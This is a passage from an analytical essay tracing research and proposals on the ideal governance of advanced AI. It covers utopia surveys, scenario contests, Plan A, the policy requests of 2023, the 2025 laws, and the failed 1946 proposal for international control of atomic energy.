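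After the 2022 defence, its author published twenty questions for people who might want to work on ideal governance. He asked whether the history of utopianism shows that there is something dangerous about the practice itself, and why there had been relatively little research on AI ideal governance. He left both questions open.

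## 2021 to 2026: attempts to describe a good future with advanced AI

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe called for a simple, widely appealing vision of what cooperation on AI could bring. Karnofsky looked for such visions in existing writing and found that hardly anyone produced them. He had hoped to find social scientists working out which arrangements would suit a much richer world, but the one relevant academic field, Utopian Studies, is made up mainly of literary critics. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky (2021) describes going to the field's small annual conference, where much of the discussion was about dystopias and people commonly told him they had come because it was close by.

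Karnofsky doubted that Popper's fear, that an attractive goal will excuse terrible means, explains the neglect, because people with fierce views about present policy run a similar risk and nobody mocks them for it. He thought the reason was that a much better world is hard to describe attractively. It sounds dull, because people get much of their satisfaction, and even their jokes, from conflict and difficulty. It sounds homogeneous, because the writer has to pick some way of life and the reader imagines everybody being made to live it. It also sounds alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and they sense that something is missing. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on music and chess. That ought to be an improvement, but Karnofsky pictured fake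 smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

A writer can avoid all this by describing only a framework of free choice, as Nozick did, but then readers have nothing to picture. This is awkward for Dafoe, who wanted a vision vivid enough to motivate rivals and general enough for all of them to accept.

Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder noticed in *Positive visions for AI* (2024) that early mailing-list discussions of superintelligence were about colonising the universe, but visions of AI's benefits "paradoxically shrunk" as AI came closer. They attributed this partly to the many safety researchers who think the risk of extinction is very high.

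### Karnofsky's survey

A few years before the essay, Karnofsky had collected descriptions of utopias, written some himself, and asked several hundred people to rate them out of 5. He found the respondents through Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies, so they weren't readers of his blog. No description averaged 4 or higher. The highest-rated description was the Nozick-like world of freedom and plenty that defenders of ideal governance later cited. A utopia centred on government did "horribly", which surprised him because the respondents overwhelmingly placed themselves on the political left.

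Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky reports in a companion essay, *Visualizing Utopia*, that "no one goes hungry", an end to violent conflict and an end to discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5.

A left-leaning online panel can't represent humanity, which is probably a bigger problem for these results than chance. If 300 people rated a description and their ratings typically lay about one point from the average, sampling error would be only about 0.06 points. Even that could matter if the top scores were close, and the essays don't give the winning margin. Respondents also rated paragraphs rather than institutions. The top-rated paragraph says that everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", and liking it doesn't show which constitution someone would choose. The finding that people agree more about evils to remove than about worlds to live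 in is easier to believe, since few people would object to ending hunger. But they may stop agreeing once somebody proposes the taxes or the police needed to end hunger and violence.

Karnofsky's solution was to offer a range of utopias. The most cautious is today's world without cancer, and the most radical is a world where everyone feels constant pleasure. In between, people have secure food and health and spend their time on science, games and art, though careers, jealousy and inequality still exist. One artwork, which they call a song, has the listener live through a simulation of fifty years of somebody's life, including a marriage and a divorce, so that a tune in a bar at the end has its full effect.

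Karnofsky's most political idea is a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds. Anyone can design another world and add it. Everyone chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, someone might choose to forget that the room exists and then return to it after ten years. Such a rule improves on a bare right to leave because it protects people who don't know there is anywhere else to go. But Karnofsky adds in a footnote that people who remember the room can't reliably convince those who chose to forget it that it exists. Some authority must therefore control what people can tell or prove to one another in every world, and he doesn't say who that authority is or how anyone could replace it. He expected people to reach a good future through many small steps and never meant the room as a plan.

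### Six economies and a contest

The World Economic Forum's 2021 report *Positive AI Economic Futures* stays closer to present institutions. It is based on workshops with economists, AI researchers and science fiction writers, and it outlines six good outcomes for an economy in which machines do much of the work.

| Scenario | What is good about it | Main policies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | People worldwide share the gains from AI | International taxes, better unemployment insurance |
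| Realigned companies | Large firms serve the public without too much power | New ownership structures, competition law |
| Flexible labour markets | Workers move into new occupations | Retraining, stronger safety nets |
| Human-centric AI | Developers build tools that raise demand for workers | Incentives for such tools, taxes on automation |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines take the dangerous and boring tasks | Stronger unions, workers on company boards |
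| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People need to work less and find meaning elsewhere | Basic income, support for community life |

These scenarios describe benefits and attach policies to them, and they usefully show that the benefits conflict. A government that taxes automation to preserve jobs works against one that wants its citizens to stop needing jobs. The scenarios contain much less about who holds power. In most of them, existing states pass the laws and existing elections change the government, which is reasonable for a report about employment. International taxation is an exception, because a country that hosts the richest AI firms would have to agree to give up revenue.

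The main organised attempt to get people to describe whole societies was a worldbuilding contest that the Future of Life Institute ran in 2022, with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to set their worlds in 2045 and assume that AGI had existed for at least five years. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, that India, Africa and South America were rising, and that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. The rules allowed worlds with problems but not dystopias.

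Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions and a piece of art, music or video. For the timeline, entrants had to explain how their world came about, which writers of utopias usually skip. One of the questions asked how people had kept AGI safe and under control. The rules already guaranteed that they had, so entrants needed a plausible story but didn't have to show that the method would work against rivals who wanted to win.

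*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, won a second prize and is one of the entries most concerned with institutions. Its communities use AI to help them try out many new forms of government, and they rely heavily on forecasting. One way to organise forecasting is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if unemployment falls below 5%. A price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance that it will. To compare two policies, officials can open a market for each and cancel all trades in the market whose policy they don't adopt. Hanson, who criticised the long reflection, has proposed basing a whole government on this method. Elected representatives would define success, and markets would be used to pick the policies most likely to achieve it.

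Under such a government, it is clear who decides what. Markets would settle disputes about facts well if they were large and the outcomes were easy to measure, but the representatives would still have to fight over what to measure. Markets are also poor at pricing the risk of human extinction, because traders who bet on it correctly could never be paid.

### Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to change the rivals' incentives. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that AI could make the total gains so large that each party would do better to secure a share than to risk fighting for everything. Dafoe's agenda had mentioned the idea only in a footnote.

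A small model, with illustrative figures that are not Drexler's, shows how the argument works. In it, two powers start out equally rich. If they cooperate, each one's wealth grows by the same factor. If they fight, the winner gets both shares of the larger total and the loser stays as rich as it is today. The table shows the probability of winning above which fighting looks better than cooperating.

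| Growth under cooperation | If each doubling of wealth is worth the same | If each extra dollar is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 33% |
| 10 times | 77% | 47% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 50% |

With thousandfold growth, the winner of a fight gains one extra doubling, while the loser misses about ten. A power that values each doubling equally would need to be very confident of winning to take that risk. This reasoning is the strength of Drexler's idea, and it doesn't require either side to be generous.

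The last column shows where Drexler's argument is weak. A ruler who wants as many galaxies as possible values each additional one about as much as the last, so he would fight whenever his chance of winning was better than even, however large the gains became. A ruler who cares only about being ahead of his rival gets nothing from growth that they share equally. Both sides also have to believe in the gains before they arrive, and a government that expects its rival to attack may strike first even if it would have preferred to share. The argument explains why people might want an agreement, but it doesn't cover who would enforce one or who would settle disputes over things nobody can make more of, such as a holy site.

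### Philosophers and company leaders

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that humanity has reached the limits of technology and solved its political problems well enough, then asks what people would do with themselves when machines can do everything better. The loss of purpose is a real philosophical problem, and in discussing it Bostrom takes seriously the "dull" utopia of Karnofsky's essay. But by assuming good government, he leaves out the subject of his own list of policy desiderata.

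Anthropic's Amodei went further into politics in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Much of the essay is about benefits. He thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he hopes for similar gains in mental health and in poor countries. In the chapter on peace and governance, he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips, keep adversaries from catching up and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that accept its leadership, until its remaining opponents found it better to give in. Within democracies, he hopes AI could make courts more impartial and help citizens get the services they are entitled to.

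In this vision, democracies govern and the coalition's superior strength settles the largest disputes. Elections still change each country's leaders, but Amodei wants the balance of power between countries to last. He calls the result a possible "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He gives no procedure for removing the coalition if its members stop being democratic. A coalition that can keep every rival from catching up would have much of the power that Finnveden and colleagues thought was necessary for value lock-in.

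Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) says less about institutions. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become cheap and that life will remain recognisable, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and then wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users could do as they liked within broad limits set by society. He urges the world to start discussing those limits soon, but doesn't say who would take part, how they would reach a decision or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

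In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), the political theorist Danielle Allen and her colleagues propose "power-sharing liberalism". They think people need both private freedoms and a share in political decisions to flourish, whereas liberals have often treated the second as a useful extra. They also think no group should be able to dominate another. In their view, governments should therefore hire people who understand AI, invest in democracy and use AI to provide public goods, as well as limit its harms.

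Their answers to the three questions are familiar. Citizens govern through representatives, courts and legislatures settle disputes, and elections move power from one party to another. This is the most complete account of institutions among these four works, largely because the institutions already exist. It fits a democracy that regulates companies weaker than itself, but is less useful for dealing with a company that becomes stronger than the state, or for a bargain between the United States and China, only one of which holds competitive elections.

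### Plan A

The most detailed vision published in 2026 is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence for ten years, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the text, the group had the United States make only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when it benefits them.

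The agreement is meant to work without trust between the two countries. Both would order the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That gives the agreement a deadline, which is one reason the forecasters don't propose a permanent ban. Instead, the two governments would together raise a common limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They would keep AIs at that level in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment.

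The plan also includes a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But the plan doesn't rely on abundance to keep the peace. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of nine in ten years and could crush China. The parties therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that they all monitor. This directly addresses the fear of falling behind, which Drexler's argument handles badly.

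Two governments run the regime. Other countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that get access to the AIs, some data centres and part of the wealth in return for following the rules. The essay describes including them as "a nice gesture" because they couldn't do much with AI anyway. That may be a fair estimate of their power, but most of humanity would live under rules it had almost no part in making.

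Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president still makes everyday decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This would block some of the worst abuses of power, but the AI would have to be able to recognise a coup. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election and each gave orders, the AI would have to decide which of them was president, which is a decision about policy as well as sovereignty.

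The later stages depend even more on AIs. AIs given the values of countries, companies or individuals settle conflicts through bargaining that humans can't follow. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author commented that people should mostly be handing the remaining problems to the AIs by the time of the epilogue. He agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. After about a decade of inspections, the scenario thus ends close to the starting point of Yudkowsky's proposal. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* gives a less hopeful version of the same idea, saying that the best plan anyone had was still basically to ask AI what to do "and hope property rights hold".

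The other gap is political will. The forecasters hope that trustworthy AI advisers will persuade voters and politicians to choose well, but the first agreement has to come before the best of those advisers exist. A reader of the announcement pointed out that politicians would first have to accept that AI and China are a single problem, which many don't. The reader also thought the scenario ignored the obvious possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. If it did, the government would own the firms it was supposed to restrain as one of the two parties to the agreement.

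### Have any of these visions changed what people do?

The evidence is thin, and most of it shows only that people paid attention. Vice President Vance has said that he read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, but that scenario warned about how things might go wrong, so his reading it is little evidence that a positive vision can be influential. Timewell (2026), a company blog, reports that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, after his team had published a one-page policy summary. The testimony gave legislators a chance to adopt the team's ideas, but it doesn't show that they have.

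One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* couldn't tell whom such scenarios were for, saying that politicians don't know or care about much of what is in them. The forecasters moved the question of which auction should divide up the galaxies out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement, because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. The expected audience therefore changed the scenario, though any effect the scenario had on that audience is harder to document.

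The older examples are not much stronger. *What if AI development goes well* cites Al Gore's 1994 speech about a "planetary information network" to show that an ideal can motivate people. But Congress had passed Gore's bill to fund high-speed computer networks three years earlier, so the speech can't have caused the law. Gore may have had the vision long before the speech, but then its influence is hard to separate from his other reasons for backing the bill.

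The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two scenarios for 2035, one based on AI that remains a tool and the other on technologies that favour defence over attack. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about the milestones in each, a step towards making the scenarios checkable, and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. Forecasts can show whether the world is moving towards a scenario. To find out whether the scenario contributed, researchers would also need to know what governments and companies had planned to do before they read it.

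## 2021 to 2024: what governments and funders asked for instead

In January 2022, AI governance researcher Sam Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in the field out of concern for the very long run. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, arranged their work by how close it was to practice. Strategy researchers identify high-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. Tactics researchers look for plans to achieve those goals. Others turn the plans into precise policies, campaign for those policies, carry them out, or recruit and train newcomers.

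Ideal governance has no separate place in this sequence. Clarke's examples of strategy research are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, studies of why it might be dangerous, and estimates of how suddenly it will improve. Ideal governance might still belong under strategy, because judging the odds of a good outcome requires some idea of what one is. Clarke put the Windfall Clause under tactics, as a plan for weakening the incentive to race and reducing inequality. One reader doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

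The term still appeared elsewhere. In a 2022 table of the field's work, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas put "desiderata for ideal AI governance" at the end of a list of things to understand about the problem.

### Five notes out of 796

The next year, *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas 2023) reviewed the literature much more fully. Maas defines the field's task as helping the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and then make the transition to that world. The first half of that definition is very close to ideal governance, but it takes up little of the review. The part on "ideal AI governance" has three short entries: the qualities of good governance, how to weigh different good outcomes against one another, and the trade-offs in designing international institutions. One entry on how fast people have finished big projects, such as Disneyland and the iPod, is longer than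 the three combined.

The review's numbered notes mostly give the sources for each point, so a reader can use them to estimate roughly how much of the literature is about the institutions of a world that already has advanced AI.

| What the count includes | Notes | Share of 796 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part on ideal AI governance | 5 | 0.6% |
| Also notes elsewhere on value lock-in, new voting methods, visions of good outcomes and institutional design | 18 | 2.3% |
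| Also every note on proposed international projects, treaties, dialogues and agencies | 45 | 5.7% |

The middle row is probably the fairest, because many of the proposals added in the last row are for managing the next few years. By comparison, 152 notes (19%) cover lessons from history.

These figures are not shares of papers, because a note may cite one work or twenty. Maas estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the research, since much of it was unpublished. If a tenth of the missing work were about ideal governance, the middle figure would rise from 2.3% to only about 4.6%. Of Clarke's 60 people, 2.3% would be between one and two researchers.

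### What policymakers took from Oxford

Clarke and Maas recorded what researchers were doing, not what anyone wanted from them. Some evidence of demand before 2021 comes from case studies that British universities must submit to show that their research has effects outside academia. These are part of the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine the universities' funding. One of them, the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* (2021), covers the Future of Humanity Institute's influence up to the end of 2020.

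Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016. The committee then recommended a standing commission to establish principles for developing and using AI. After Bostrom gave evidence in October 2017, a House of Lords committee recommended more PhD places in AI and said that applicants for research money should show they had thought about how their work might be misused. A parliamentary group cited Dafoe when it advised the government to treat AI as a national and international issue. OpenAI said it would adopt several recommendations from a report, written partly by the institute's researchers, on how developers can back up claims about their systems.

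The standing commission comes closest to ideal governance, since Dafoe also wanted to know which principles people could agree on. But the committee asked for a body to work on principles and did not adopt any from the institute.

Oxford listed the paper on twelve policy desiderata among the institute's six most important pieces of research and described the Windfall Clause as an extension of an idea in Bostrom's book, but it claimed no effect for either work. The university had a strong incentive to mention any effect it could document, so there was probably little to report. However, both works only appeared in final form in 2020, so policymakers had hardly any time to use them before the period ended.

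Bostrom had more influence on funders. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI since 2015. It told Oxford that his work on "astronomical waste", the vast number of future lives lost if humanity never settles space, was an important factor in its early interest in the long-run future. Open Philanthropy had therefore accepted a central reason for caring about the distant future, but that didn't commit it to funding research on how people should govern that future.

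### Requests after ChatGPT

Far more people wanted advice after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told an audience that he had heard their calls to act and promised prompt legislation. The Lowdown Blog (2023) pointed out that August that leaders knew they would do something but not what. Most of their proposals were broad ideas or requests for public comment and further study.

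Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who in 2021 had complained of a lack of clear intermediate goals, could now suggest some. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, explained that many people had been asking him for such ideas. Here they are in condensed form:

1. Control exports of the most capable models.
2. Require security features on advanced chips.
3. Track those chips and license large clusters of them.
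4. License the development of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.
5. Require developers to protect these models from theft.
6. Require safety tests, some by independent auditors.
7. Fund particular kinds of safety research.
8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Let developers cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.
10. Require reports of certain incidents.
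11. Clarify developers' liability for harm.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

Muehlhauser, who also sat on Anthropic's board, was giving his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. He warned that nobody had worked out the ideas in enough detail to implement them immediately, and invited readers with useful skills, contacts or money to sign up to develop or promote them. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, brought the list to a wider audience the same month.

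In a footnote he explained why he had left out new global institutions. He thought global regulation was necessary, but he hadn't seen a proposal that he expected "to be both feasible and effective". He guessed that the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with its October 2022 chip export controls. This is some of the most direct evidence about demand, because a leading grantmaker had considered proposals close to ideal governance and set them aside. But he objected to the quality of the proposals, so he might have been receptive to a feasible design.

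By July 2023 there were enough other ideas for somebody to have compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, with a comment that international agreements seemed "particularly important and neglected". That month Markus Anderljung, O'Keefe (the lead author of the Windfall Clause report) and others published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its scheme, which Maas quotes, has three parts: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply.

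In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to work together on identifying the risks of advanced AI. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. The summit did not set up an international body with power over developers.

### What the requests left open

The 2023 requests overlap with Dafoe's questions of 2018, as three examples show.

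| Request in 2023 | Nearest question from 2018 | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to develop a frontier model | Which arrangements give enough security at the least cost to autonomy? | Who appoints the licensing officials, and what they should refuse to license |
| A way to shut down large computing clusters | Which division of powers would resist capture? | Who may give the order, and who may overrule it |
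| Clear liability for harm | How should institutions mediate between groups with conflicting values? | What to do when AI changes a society in ways that some welcome and others hate |

The shutdown switch is the clearest case, because an engineer can build one that works within seconds, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it. Suppose a president orders a shutdown and says a company is training a dangerous model, while the company says its only offence was to support the opposition. Much of Muehlhauser's list would supply the surveillance and shutdown powers discussed in the Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 agenda, but would leave the problem of controlling whoever holds them.

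A defender of the 2023 approach can reply that existing US institutions can already control the regulator. Congress would write the licensing law, judges could overturn an unlawful shutdown, and voters could remove the president. This is a good reason not to draft a new constitution before regulating a company. The argument is weaker if AI undermines those courts and elections, and people in other countries would still have no vote.

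### Which causes fit the dates?

The requests of 2023 came too late to explain why Clarke found no separate place for ideal governance in January 2022. They better explain why the subject didn't recover when attention and money arrived, because researchers who wanted to be useful had a long list of more immediate things to do.

Dafoe's departure is another possible cause. In 2021 he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and GovAI left Oxford to become an independent organisation. Losing its founder can't have helped the cluster, but his slides of January 2019 listed only one project under ideal governance, so the cluster had hardly grown while he was in charge. Some of his colleagues left even earlier. Miles Brundage, who had written the case for conditional optimism about AI, stopped working at Oxford nine days before the agenda came out, according to the university's staff list.

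The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after both Clarke's map and Maas's review. In its closing statement, the institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Work on ideal governance tailed off at about the time of the freeze, well before the closure. The freeze prevented the group that had produced most of this work from replacing people who left, but it applied to every subject the institute studied. GovAI was free of the freeze from 2021, yet its best-known later work, including *Frontier AI Regulation*, was about nearer-term problems.

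At least some researchers also came to expect AGI sooner. Dafoe (2022) reported in his Oxford Handbook chapter that machine learning researchers gave broadly human-level AI an 8% chance of arriving within one decade and a 22% chance within two, and thought it more likely than not by 2060. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it. These dates come from different groups, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind.

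Clarke noted that if transformative AI is near, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising. That counts against ideal governance research, which would start by recruiting constitutional scholars. But the 2018 agenda treated the same possibility as a reason to work on age-old questions about good government, because "we may soon need to implement our best answer". Shorter timelines make an answer more urgent but leave less time to find one. They also can't explain the gap in Clarke's map, since the usual survey estimates at that time still placed transformative AI decades away.

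Worsening relations between the United States and China may also have mattered. The Future of Humanity Institute's agenda cited the "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West as a reason to hope for agreement on AI. Four years later the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the cooperation that ideal governance presupposes seemed less realistic. But no one seems to have given this as a reason for leaving the subject.

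We have no testimony from any researcher who abandoned ideal governance for one of these reasons. Going by the dates, the hiring freeze and the bottlenecks Muehlhauser described in 2021 best fit the early years, and the rush of policy requests best fits the period from 2023.

### Normative work in political science

Scholars in other fields continued to work on some of the questions without a request from policymakers. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) set out a programme for studying how the world governs AI and how it ought to. The six work at Swedish universities, five as political scientists and one as a legal scholar, so most come from the discipline Dafoe had hoped to recruit from.

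A Council of Europe inventory recorded 154 AI initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and 166 by international organisations. But Tallberg and colleagues found research on the ethics of global AI governance "surprisingly sparse", because most ethicists wrote about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

They proposed concentrating on two ideals, justice (who owes what to whom) and democracy (who has political power over whom). Researchers can apply each ideal to how people make decisions or to the results.

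- A just procedure treats like cases alike, unlike recruitment software that favours men.
- A just outcome might compensate workers who lose their jobs to automation with a share of the gains.
- A democratic procedure gives the people affected a say in the rules.
- A democratic outcome includes decision-makers who answer to the public and respond to it.

Tallberg and colleagues thought researchers had overlooked just outcomes and democratic procedures in particular. They pointed out that Google and the EU both say AI should not reinforce biases, but that it may matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy which of them makes the rule. They classed Dafoe's 2018 agenda among works that start with a problem or benefit and look for governance that would manage it. That describes much of the agenda, but not its questions about voting rules and who is entitled to decide.

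Unlike Dafoe, they could begin with institutions that exist or are taking shape, so they had cases to compare and a method their colleagues would recognise. The drawback is that they mention AGI only in passing. A theory of who should have a say in the EU's rules would help someone design a world authority, but it wouldn't settle what to do if one member could overpower all the rest.

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) contains a similarly modest version of Dafoe's question about conflicting values. Most people want privacy, but presumably they would give up some of it for life-saving medical treatments, and cultures will disagree about how much. Dafoe had asked in 2018 for the best ways to handle such conflicts, whereas the 2022 paper proposes finding "politically feasible ways to balance different perspectives" and to make decisions that everyone will regard as legitimate.

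### Do the laws of 2025 and 2026 ask for more?

The main new laws on the most capable models largely regulate what developers do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and has required makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce serious dangers. These duties closely resemble the requests made in 2023.

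Both laws go a little further. California's sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which could give people outside the big companies some access to the hardware. The EU's law bans certain uses of AI by anyone, including governments, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. This ban is a small constitutional protection against the misuse of AI by a state, but it doesn't specify who should control a system more capable than the state's own officials.

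Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their ability to deal with it. They argue that some policies would reduce the risks without slowing innovation much. Their approach would keep more choices open, which MacAskill also wanted from viatopia. A better-prepared government will still need some idea of what to use its new abilities for.

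The American state laws against AI personhood are the clearest exception to the focus on developers. Tennessee's law, for example, governs who can belong to the political order rather than how a company tests or reports on a model.

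## 2023 to 2026: from world government to agencies modelled on existing ones

A national law can do little about a laboratory abroad whose mistakes cross borders. Bostrom drew a drastic conclusion from this in his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, arguing that only two capacities would protect people against nearly every invention that could destroy civilisation. One is policing good enough to stop almost any individual from carrying out mass destruction, which was the purpose of his "freedom tags". The other is global governance strong enough to reliably make states cooperate on the gravest problems, even when each has a powerful reason to refuse.

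His example of the second need is a world in which a nuclear power that strikes first can destroy its rival's whole arsenal. Both countries would prefer that neither attacked, but each is afraid to wait. Better policing at home doesn't help, since the governments themselves are the danger. A global authority could order every country to dismantle its weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons of its own to deter anyone who rebuilt them. Bostrom thought AI, among other technologies, might one day create similar incentives. He also doubted that the world could safely wait for a clear warning, because decades of fearing nuclear war had produced only limited disarmament.

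Bostrom called this a reason for strong global governance but left open whether the reasons against it, such as the danger of a singleton going bad, were stronger. He admitted that a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough in theory. A democratic world federation would also be enough. His argument is about how much power is needed, and it gives no reason to prefer one of these singletons over the other.

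### Four strengths of agency

Dafoe had already described some intermediate options in his 2018 agenda, as ways to avoid or end an AI race. His weakest model is an agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. He thought this "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". In the second model, the agency also checks whether countries comply, rules on violations and authorises other states to impose sanctions. In the third, the agency is strong enough to enforce its rulings itself. In the fourth, it controls the dangerous materials and has a monopoly on strategically important AI, outside the control of the great powers.

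Suppose a country secretly trains a forbidden model. Under the first arrangement, other countries could point out that it had broken the standard, if they happened to learn of it. The second agency would look for violations and might get the country's trading partners to punish it. The third could shut down the data centre by force. Under the fourth, the agency would own every data centre large enough to train such a model, so the country could not lawfully have one. Each arrangement provides more security than the one before but leaves countries less autonomy. Dafoe asked what might persuade great powers to give up so much power, and he suggested looking at when they had come closest to discussing it.

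### The Atomic Development Authority

The fourth model is named after a body that American officials proposed for nuclear technology in 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the history of that proposal for possible lessons about controlling AI.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspections alone would not work. If countries kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would always be trying to guess what the owners intended. The report therefore proposed giving the mines, the refineries and every plant with a military use to a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would also do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could still run nuclear power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The United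 States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, once the Authority existed.

The planners also thought that if the Authority collapsed, each host country would probably seize the plants on its soil, so they wanted to spread the plants in a "strategic balance" that gave no country a sudden advantage. An AI authority could spread its data centres in the same way. This might protect its members less well, because a host that got the best model a few months before the others could use it to stay ahead.

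President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations that June. Baruch made it much tougher. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment. He also left mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium to come first.

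Days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

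### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. But if the United States had disarmed first, it would have lost its main defence against the larger Soviet army. Any sequence left one side exposed for a while, and the two sides didn't trust each other enough to accept that.

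Inspection caused a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have seen much else that was useful to the Soviet Union's enemies, and Stalin did not want any foreign inspectors in the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviet government to threaten its existence.

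Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that it needed radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

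Several of the differences they list make AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Private companies build it, it is already an important part of the economy, and outsiders can't detect a training run the way they can detect a nuclear explosion. A country also gains little from more bombs once it has enough to retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. On the other hand, writing in 2021, before the American chip controls, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

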